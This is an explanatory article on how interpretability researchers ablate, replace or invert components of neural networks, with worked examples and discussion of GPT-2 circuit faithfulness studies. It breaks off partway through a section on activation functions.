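# Disabling and inverting internal components as evidence of their function

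## What it means to silence, saturate, replace or invert a component

To find out what one part of a brain or an artificial neural network does, researchers often interfere with that part and watch what changes. Neuroscientists use lesions, drugs, electric current and light. Researchers who study artificial networks overwrite numbers while the network runs, and call this ablation when the aim is to disable the part. Recordings alone can't show that a part contributes to a behaviour, because it may be active every time the behaviour occurs without helping to produce it. If changing only that part changes the behaviour, the part had some influence on it.

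A component is any part that a researcher can interfere with separately, from a single neuron to a brain area. The researcher can silence it, saturate it by holding its activity at an extreme, replace its activity with its average or with its activity from another occasion, or invert it by reversing the sign of its activity. How much influence the experiment finds depends on which intervention the researcher uses, so the same component can look essential under one and seem to do nothing under another. These interventions are easiest to define for language models, where an experimenter can read and set every internal value exactly.

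### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the update in two steps, which together come to

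h after the layer = h before the layer + the outputs of all its attention heads + the output of its MLP.

An attention head brings in information from earlier positions, giving each position a weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and converts it into logits, which are raw scores for every token that could come next. Experimenters often track the logit difference, the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer.

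Since each component adds its output to a shared sum, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution and put something else in its place, but it is easy to remove the wrong thing. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and then mixes them by multiplying by one matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing research code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution when users thought they were removing all of one head's.

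Some components are not physical units at all. Write h for a vector of activations and v for a vector of length one. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along the direction v, and a researcher can treat that number as a component. A sparse feature is a direction of this kind that comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite activations as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

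Here b is a constant, the d's are learned directions, and the f's are their strengths, which are never negative and are nearly all zero on any one input. Zeroing a feature means subtracting its f·d from h. This differs from removing everything h has along d, because other features' directions overlap with d.

### One component under each intervention

In a simple example, component A outputs a single number, which is 1, 3 or 5 equally often on ordinary inputs. Its natural range, the values it takes without interference, is therefore 1 to 5, and its mean is 3. The model's output is twice A. On the current input A is 5, so the model outputs 10. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) describes the general form of an ablation as replacing the component's output on input x with some other chosen value. Silencing, saturating, replacing and inverting a component differ only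 in which value is chosen.

| Intervention | New value, in general | New value here | Change in output | Inside the natural range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | −10 | no |
| Mean replacement | mean m over a stated set of inputs | 3 | −4 | yes |
| Resampling | A's value on another input | 1, 3 or 5 | −8, −4 or 0; −4 on average | yes |
| Saturating at the top | highest usual value | 5 | 0 | yes |
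| Saturating at twice the top | 2 × highest usual value | 10 | +10 | no |
| Steering by +2 | A + 2 | 7 | +4 | no |
| Negation | −A | −5 | −20 | no |
| Reflection about the mean | 2m − A | 1 | −8 | yes |

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. To the parts that receive the output, whatever the experimenter writes there, including zero, is a value like any other, so setting it to zero does not simply switch the component off. In the example, zero is lower than any value A ever supplies.

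The figure of −10 also combines two effects. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean, which for A is 5 = 3 + 2. Zeroing removes both parts, giving a change of −6 − 4 = −10, while mean replacement removes only the deviation, giving −4. The −10 is the figure to use when asking whether the model could do without A altogether, and the −4 when asking how far the model relies on A's changes from one input to the next, because the other 6 is present whatever the input.

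Replacing a unit's activation with its mean is the same as setting it to zero if the mean is zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in several language models, on units selected for their role in grammar. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose mean activations are close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or above. In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

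Mean replacement requires stating which inputs the mean is taken over, because the result depends on them. If A is averaged over inputs where it is 1 or 3, the replacement value would be 2 and the change would be −6. If A is averaged over inputs like the current one, the replacement value would be 5 and the intervention would have no effect.

The sign of the change also depends on the input. Where A is 1, mean replacement raises the output by 4, but its average effect across the three kinds of input is zero. Experimenters therefore use a measure in which positive and negative changes cannot cancel, such as the squared change, which averages 46.7 under zeroing, 21.3 under resampling and 10.7 under mean replacement. Li and Janson show that when the later computation that takes A's value as input is linear, replacing A with its mean gives the smallest average squared change of any constant.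 Resampling gives twice the average squared change of mean replacement because the replacement value varies as widely as the original.

That guarantee does not hold when the reader is non-linear. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that holding a unit at its mean hurt the network more than holding it at zero. To address this, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least damage. Later experiments on a GPT-2 circuit show how much the choice of replacement can change a result.

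Li and Janson draw a distinction between deletion and spoofing that underlies these choices. Deletion removes information the model was using, while spoofing feeds in false information or a combination of values that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier distinguishes input x from input x′ by component A alone. If that information is deleted, the classifier should assign each answer a probability of 50%. If A's value is instead copied over from x′, the classifier assigns all the probability to the wrong answer. The measured damage is far greater in the second case, although A was equally important in both.

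Copying a real value can also put the model as a whole in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. The value 1 is ordinary for A, but it may never occur alongside the values the other components take on an input where A would be 5. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Nearly any interference therefore produces a combination of values that doesn't occur on ordinary inputs.

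Unlike replacement with either constant, resampling lets the experimenter choose the input that supplies the new value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Zeroing a component disturbs everything it carries, such as the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Taking the component's value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so an effect on the answer suggests that the component carries information about the landmark. Taking the value from the Italian version of the sentence tests whether the component carries information about the language. Each test gives evidence only about what differs between the two prompts.

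Holding A at 5 has no effect on the current input, but it raises the output by 8 wherever A would have been 1, so the lack of effect on one input doesn't show that A is irrelevant. Saturation also destroys as much information as zeroing does, because a component stuck at 5 no longer distinguishes one input from another. Pushing a component far above its usual range causes a different problem. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) describes attention heads that help a model follow instructions about which kind of input to rely on. Researchers amplified these heads by increasing factors, and at a factor of 18 the behaviour that the heads support fell to almost nothing. A failure at that strength is weak evidence of what the heads do at ordinary strength.

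Negation and reflection preserve all the information in a component's output. A component that outputs −5, −3 and −1 still separates the three kinds of input. If inversion has a large effect, it is therefore because later parts of the model depend on the sign of A, or on whether A is above or below the reference value, and not because information was lost.

### The same operations on a direction

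For a direction v of length one, the interventions act on the coordinate h·v and leave everything at right angles to v untouched:

- projecting out: h − (h·v)v
- reflecting: h − 2(h·v)v
- setting to a value q: h + (q − h·v)v

The other two formulas are special cases of the last one. Setting q = 0 projects out v, which is the equivalent of zeroing for a direction. Setting q = −h·v reflects h along v through the origin, which is negation, and q = 2m − h·v reflects it about a mean m. If h is (5, 12) and v points along the first axis, then h·v is 5, like A. Projecting out v gives (0, 12), reflecting through the origin gives (−5, 12), and setting the first coordinate to a mean of 3 gives (3, 12).

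*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses the form of projection common in work on language models. The researchers average activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other to get a direction v, and project v out of the activations at every token position in every layer. If they removed v in only one layer, a later layer could add it back.

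Reflecting the vector (5, 12) to (−5, 12) keeps its length at 13, while setting the first coordinate to zero shortens it to 12. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, observed that activations within a layer have roughly the same length, and that steering with a large multiple of a direction breaks this pattern and can produce gibberish. To preserve length, their method reflects activations from the untruthful side of a learned boundary to the truthful side, then rotates them by a learned angle. It raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 chat model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 29.6 to 51.8 percent. Without the learned angle, accuracy was only 30.1 percent, so preserving length was not enough to make the model's answers much more truthful.

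Resampling a direction means setting the coordinate along it to its value on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can give the direction a role it does not normally have. For example, suppose h has two coordinates. The first is 5 on inputs that show some behaviour and 1 on inputs that do not, but no later part uses it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 on both kinds of input.

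If v lies halfway between the two axes, v = (1, 1)/√2, then copying the value along v from (5, 0) into (1, 0) gives (3, 2). The two points differ only in the first coordinate, which has no influence on the output, but the copy carries that difference into the second coordinate, which is normally silent. The second coordinate goes from 0 to 2 and the output changes, which wrongly suggests that the model stores the distinction along v. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real models, in a task that requires picking the right name and in the recall of facts. They consider the residual stream less prone to this illusion than the inside of an MLP layer.

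### When inversion adds something to silencing

In the table, negation has twice the effect of zeroing (−20 against −10), and reflection about the mean has twice the effect of mean replacement (−8 against −4). The same ratio holds for every linear reader, meaning one whose output is wA + c. Zeroing changes the output by −wA and negation changes it by −2wA. Replacing A with any reference value r changes the output by w(r − A), and reflecting A about r changes it by 2w(r − A). An experimenter who knows the reader is linear and already has the zeroing result therefore learns nothing more by negating.

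Other readers give other ratios. For A = 5:

| Output | Zeroing | Negation | Negation ÷ zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | −10 | −20 | 2 |
| A³ | −125 | −250 | 2 |
| A if positive, otherwise 0 | −5 | −5 | 1 |
| A² | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if A + 4 is above zero, otherwise 0 | 0 | −1 | undefined |

A ratio near one suggests that the reader responds the same way to all negative values, and a ratio near zero suggests that it responds to the size of A but not its sign. A ratio of two means only that the reader responds equally strongly on the two sides of zero at that distance. It does not prove linearity, because a reader that cubes its input also gives a ratio of two.

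The bottom row is the disputed case. Suppose A contributes 5, a component B contributes 4, and the model answers yes whenever A + B is above zero. The sum is 9, so the model answers yes. Zeroing A leaves 4, and the answer is still yes. Negating A gives −5 + 4 = −1, and the answer becomes no.

One can interpret the flip as revealing a contribution from A that B had hidden. A adds 5 to the sum, more than B does, and would be enough to produce the same answer without B. Removing A doesn't change the yes-or-no answer because B keeps the sum above the line. Negating A lowers the sum by 10, twice as much as removing it, enough to bring it below the line despite B.

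But A never takes the value −5. When B is 4, the answer is yes whether A is 1, 3 or 5, so A's ordinary variation makes no difference to the answer. A component that output 5 on every input, and so carried no information, would also flip the answer when negated. Mean replacement and resampling would correctly leave the answer unchanged. On this reading, the experimenter created the role by supplying a value from outside A's natural range.

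Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree over whether a role means any effect on the sum or only an effect that decides between answers the model really gives. If the experimenter records the sum instead of the answer, zeroing A lowers it from 9 to 4, which shows A's contribution without negation. The experimenter can also check how far B varies. If B drops to −4 on some inputs, then A = 5 gives yes and A = 1 gives no, so A decides the answer within its natural range. If B never drops below 4, negating A shows how large A is relative to the threshold and nothing about how the model reaches its ordinary answers.

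Accuracy can make a real contributor look unimportant if intervening on it doesn't change the model's answer, or make one of many contributors look solely responsible if it does. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures, such as the logit difference, when a researcher is still exploring. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from a task where GPT-2 must choose between two names. Removing one sparse feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that feature's preferred name was the right answer. The average logit difference had been 3.71 before the removal. With fifteen such features removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98 percent of prompts.

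### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the component's value alone produces the behaviour. Both claims hold only under stated conditions, and neither implies the other. Experimenters test them with a matched pair of inputs, only one of which produces the behaviour. Removal tests necessity by replacing the component's value on that input with its value on the other. Installation tests sufficiency by copying the value in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising.

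Changing the example so that zero is an ordinary value shows how they differ. A now supplies 5 or 0, and B supplies 4 or 0. Both are on for one input and off for the matched input, and the model answers yes when their sum exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 6 makes this an AND gate, because a yes requires both components, and a threshold of 0 makes it an OR gate, because either one is enough.

| | Remove A only | Remove A and B | Install A only | Install A and B |
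|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate (sum above 6) | no | no | no | yes |
| OR gate (sum above 0) | yes | no | yes | yes |

Each component of an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient for the output, while each component of an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. An experimenter who only removes components one at a time will therefore find both components of an AND gate but neither component of an OR gate. One who only installs them one at a time will find the reverse.

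In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked this out for automated searches for the components behind a behaviour. Most of these searches rely on removal, so they miss some or all of the OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions sum and both removal and installation find every member. They use the two tests together to sort the connections. A connection that only removal finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that only installation finds belongs to an OR gate. In the language models they examined, OR gates mostly joined backup routes for one function, and AND gates joined different functions that the task needed together.

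Sufficiency is the easier claim to overstate. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two stages. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Installing the neuron's value is enough to restore the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output. Installing only the head's output does not restore it if the word at the second position is wrong. Removal identifies the head, the neuron and both words. The neuron is therefore sufficient only in the sense that all the necessary information passes through it at that point. The rest of the model also keeps running, and for this reason *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that restoring a behaviour by replacement does not prove that the selected heads could produce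 it on their own.

### Direct and total effects

A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components add. In the earlier example, the output was 2A and A was 5. If a later component C takes A as its input and adds −A, the output becomes 10 − 5 = 5. Zeroing A and letting C respond brings the output to 0, so the total effect is −5. Zeroing A's own contribution while holding C at −5 brings the output to −5, so the direct effect is −10. Keeping A's own contribution while letting C respond as if A were zero brings the output to 10, so the indirect effect is +5. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because every step is linear, but in general they need not.

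So A can have a small total effect even when its direct effect is large. C could be an ordinary part of the computation that reduces A's contribution, or a backup that compensates for the loss of A (self-repair).

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured the direct, total and indirect effects of replacing the output of an attention head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". For the direct effect, they ran the model normally, then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and added the replacement. For the total effect, they replaced the output at the head itself and let the later layers respond. For the indirect effect, they did the same but put the head's original output back in the final residual stream.

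They then measured what share of the head's help in predicting text came from passages that called for a successor. By direct effect, the share was 38 percent under mean replacement and 33 percent under resampling. By total effect, it was 27 and 30 percent, and by indirect effect, about 6 percent under either method. These are shares of three different totals, so they can't be subtracted from one another, but they are consistent with a head that helps predict successors mostly by writing directly to the output.

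Experimenters can also block some indirect routes and leave others open. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) likens zeroing a head to knocking out a gene, and distinguishes full ablation from "pattern-preserving" ablation, which removes the head's contribution to what later heads write but keeps its contribution to where they attend. A head that mainly directs the attention of later heads would look unimportant in the pattern-preserving test.

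Apart from the final rescaling, the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so negating a head should have about twice the direct effect of zeroing it. If the ratio of the total effects is far from two, that suggests the rescaling is contributing or later components respond differently to a reversed signal than to a missing one.

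## Zero, mean or another input's value in a GPT-2 circuit

Much of the argument about replacement values has centred on how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the difference between the two scores, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56.

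Their explanation was a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that produces a behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main path has three steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Others carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads, called name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right name less likely and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the name movers.

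### Testing a circuit by replacing everything else

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran the model while overwriting the output of every attention head outside it. If the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task, the model should still favor the right name. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 percent of it, a score researchers call the circuit's faithfulness. The MLPs kept running, so the 87 percent reflects the 26 heads and all the MLPs together. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

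More than one circuit can score highly. A smaller version without the backup heads and the opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues so also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing how the two behaved. They behaved alike when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up one whole class. When the researchers searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, the gap between their logit differences reached as much as 3.09.

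Later work often measures faithfulness against a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

(circuit's score − score with everything replaced) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything replaced).

The baseline also depends on the replacement. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. If replacing everything brings the logit difference to 0, faithfulness is 3/4, or 75 percent. If replacing everything brings it to −2, so that the wrong name has the higher logit, faithfulness is 5/6, or 83 percent, although the circuit's logit difference is still 3.

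Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its mean instead of zero, because later components might rely on the average output as a constant offset and because zeroing gave noisy results. Every prompt in the task repeats one name, so a mean over those prompts would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Ann and Bob went to the store, Carl gave a drink to". They took a separate average for each template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

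In general, mean replacement and resampling delete what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant, while zeroing deletes both. For a head that carried all three kinds of information below, the options would work out as follows:

| Replacement value | Which name is right | That a name is repeated | That a name comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over two-name prompts | lost | kept | kept |
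| Mean over three-name prompts | lost | lost | kept |
| Value from one three-name prompt | lost, and other names supplied | lost | kept |
| Value from the same prompt with the two names' roles swapped | reversed | kept | kept |
| Mean over general text | lost | lost | mostly lost |
| Zero | lost | lost | lost |

"Mean replacement" therefore covers several different tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. They then looked for the fewest parts that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark, with everything else frozen at its average over all the training data. Using this average also removes information that all the prompts in one task share. The quotation-mark circuit needed 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across their tasks,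 performance fell severely when they froze the circuit instead and left the rest of the model running.

### How far the score moves

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varying the details of the test. They identified six choices an experimenter has to make, and found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of choices.

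One choice is whether to overwrite nodes or edges. A node is a component, and an edge is the connection that carries one component's output to one later component. *MechRL* (2026) reports roughly 32,000 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by overwriting nodes, so the heads they kept could still influence one another through connections that their description left out.

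When Miller and colleagues overwrote edges instead, the score rose sharply. In the version closest to Wang and colleagues' description, with edges overwritten at specific token positions, the typical score was close to 150 percent. A score above 100 percent means the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Such a circuit matches the model poorly, though it might look successful if judged only on whether it can do the task.

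Resampling from the three-name prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Overwriting at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. One likely reason is that an average over a few prompts retains traces of their particular names.

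The order of averaging also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on one prompt, and they are 0.5 and 1.5 on another. Both average 2.25, so the score is 100 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 300, which average 187.5. Miller and colleagues found that this second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

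The example also shows that errors can cancel out in an average. On the real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher when the sentence opened with the name it later repeated. The original 87 percent correctly measures the circuit under one particular test. If the researchers had used another test during the search, they might have included different connections.

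Some results are less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. Disabling a selected group of heads brought accuracy on the "plus one" answers to 0 percent and accuracy on the ordinary sums to 100 percent under all three methods tried: zeroing, mean replacement and replacement from a matched prompt. This agreement makes it unlikely that one odd replacement value produced the effect.

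*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in the GPT-2 task by the effect of removing each one alone, then checked how well the ranking picked out the known backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeroing, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* measures how results depend on the replacement by retesting a fixed set of heads under several kinds.

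### The case for resampling and the case against it

Before Miller and colleagues ran their tests, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, had argued for resampling as the default. Their method, *Causal scrubbing*, tests an explanation of a network by swapping in values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. An appendix gives three arguments against using zero or the mean to test whether a component is irrelevant.

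First, the component may never output zero or its mean. If it outputs only 1 or 5 and its mean is 3, then 3 never occurs, and nothing in training determined how later layers respond to it. Resampling uses a value that the component produces on another input, though its combination with the model's other values may be new.

The second argument, which follows from this, concerns a hypothetical model that predicts a number and happens to predict higher whenever an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean replacement then worsens predictions that were already too high, which makes the component look useful, and improves predictions that were too low, which makes it look harmful. According to the appendix, using the component's values on randomly chosen inputs avoids both errors.

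The third argument is the most contentious. Suppose a model was trained with dropout, which randomly silences parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 is silent. If the experimenter sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over, performance barely changes, and M2 looks irrelevant. If the experimenter gives M2 a value from another input, M3 stays off, the model uses the wrong value, and performance drops. In the appendix, this drop counts as evidence of M2's real role.

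Under Li and Janson's distinction between deletion and spoofing, much of the same drop would count as spoofing, because the model is acting on false information from M2. Both descriptions of the drop are accurate, since resampling shows that the model normally uses M2, and zeroing shows that it could do nearly as well without it. Resampling is therefore a strict test of the claim that a component doesn't matter, because swapping in any of an irrelevant component's ordinary values should leave performance unchanged. It is a less reliable measure of how much performance would be lost without the component.

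The main objection to resampling is that it pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues found a clear case in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on prompts that ask whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing everything in the model with means brought accuracy to about 33 percent, the same as guessing. Replacing everything with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport brought it to 0. A circuit proposed in an earlier study also scored 0 under resampling but did far better under mean replacement. The earlier study only tried to find where the model recalls the fact, so the score of 0 doesn't refute it.

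Repeating the test with many different replacement prompts would not have helped here, because every one of them named a wrong sport. Mean replacement sets a component to its average value and measures the model's output, whereas repeated resampling tries many values and averages the outputs. The two results agree when later layers respond linearly, but otherwise they can differ widely. The choice of replacement prompts can reduce the bias. In the GPT-2 task, a three-name prompt usually contains neither of the names whose scores the experimenter compares. If the prompt instead swaps the two names' roles, every replaced component pushes the output towards the wrong name, and the circuit has to outweigh their combined effect.

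Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation helps to define the circuit's task, and did not declare any one value correct. They showed this on a tiny transformer whose weights had been compiled from a known program. For each position in a string of letters, the program outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One connection in the network matters only because it carries the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. The circuit works without this connection under resampling, which preserves the position information, but needs it under zeroing, which destroys that information. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

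An earlier study tested automated methods that searched by resampling, but it compared their results with the circuit found by zeroing, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit found by resampling and ran all three methods on edges, each one recovered the circuit perfectly.

For the GPT-2 task, they suggest zeroing if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and using the mean if the question is only how the model picks which name to produce. The first suggestion is debatable because zeroing also gives later layers a value they may never have received. An average over general text would remove most of the same information with a less unusual value.

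Their reply works well where two methods remove different information, but less well for the difference between averaging over the three-name prompts and resampling from them, because both remove the same information about the current prompt. That difference must come from the values each method inserts.

### The constant that does the least damage

To limit the damage from the inserted value, Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces component A with the constant

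a* = the value of a that minimises the average, over the task's inputs, of loss(model with A set to a, original model).

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the value step by step to reduce the loss.

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Resampling, for example, amounts to picking a constant at random, so its average loss is the average of those constants' losses, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the earlier example, where the output is 2A and A is 1, 3 or 5, fixing A at 1, 3 or 5 gives average squared changes of 26.7, 10.7 and 26.7. Resampling gives the average of these, 21.3, while the best constant, 3, gives 10.7.

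Li and Janson compared the methods on each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using Wang and colleagues' task. They also ranked the components by a matched replacement, which takes a component's value from the same sentence with different random names, and checked how closely each method's ranking agreed with this ranking.

| Method | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched replacement |
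|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean replacement | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, and mean replacement about three times as much. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, because the best constant gives the model no more information about the current prompt than the other values do. Optimal ablation is mathematically guaranteed to do the least damage, but the gap didn't have to be this large. Its size is good evidence that most of the damage the usual methods measure on this task doesn't come from lost information.

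The same pattern appeared in the circuit search. With 1,000 edges kept and the rest replaced by optimal ablation's fitted constants, the best circuit's loss was 32 percent lower than under matched replacement, 62 percent lower than under mean replacement and 88 percent lower than under resampling. The choice of method also affected how the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand compared with those found by search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss than the manual one. Under each of the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual one and 84 to 85 percent less loss.

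Li and Janson take this as support for their method, because the manual circuit came from careful analysis of the model, and a good test should rate it highly. That argument assumes that the manual circuit is nearly right, which its failure on the hardest completeness test gives some reason to doubt. The fitted constants can't carry information about which name is right, but they can supply anything that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. A low loss under optimal ablation therefore shows that, with the rest of the model held at a favourable setting, the circuit can do the part of the task that varies between prompts. It doesn't show that the circuit could produce the shared part.

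### Circuits for six tasks, tested twice

The studies so far mostly test whether a circuit can do its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more to that task than to others. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

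For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part contributed to the answer and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons, using two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

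Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. A task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of the components picked out for a single example under EAP-IG and 78.4 percent under RelP, compared with only 3.9 and 4.5 percent for circuits of neurons. Under EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did, while for neurons the gap was 29.4 points. In the base Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task needs.

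Zero is an arbitrary value, so Li and Subramani repeated the tests using mean values instead, averaged over altered versions of the target task's prompts that have a different answer. The table gives both sets of results. Necessity here is the drop in accuracy minus the drop from removing a random set of the same size and kind, divided by normal accuracy.

| Circuit | Necessity: zeroing | Necessity: mean | Specificity gap: zeroing | Specificity gap: mean |
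|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The conclusions held under both replacements, whose accuracy losses correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks. The correlations were lower for neurons, at 0.86 and 0.80, and neuron circuits looked somewhat more specific under mean replacement. Necessity dropped most in the two Llama models' RelP neuron circuits, from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36.

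This stability is compatible with what Miller and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, while the faithfulness tests replaced almost everything outside the circuit. Li and Subramani also compared each removal with another of the same type. Any general damage from zeroing would therefore affect both sides of the comparison, and much of it would cancel.

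The method for choosing the parts made a bigger difference. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Testing one circuit under several replacement values therefore does not show whether another search method would have found a different circuit.

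In a further experiment on the indirect-object task, using sparse features in Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Zeroing the top tenth of the features for each prompt divided the probability of the right name by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

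## Neurons for which zero is an ordinary value

In the GPT-2 circuit, zeroing a component often did far more damage than the lost information could explain. Zeroing can also make a component look less important than it is. If a neuron's output is already near zero on the test inputs, setting it to zero changes almost nothing, so the neuron looks idle even if the model depends on that output staying near zero. This error can occur in recent language models because their neurons' activation functions let small negative values through.

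### Information below zero

The weighted sum that an MLP neuron takes is its pre-activation, and the non-linear function that follows is its activation function. Many older networks use ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Most recent models use smoother functions, such as SiLU. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, define the two as

- ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)
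- SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

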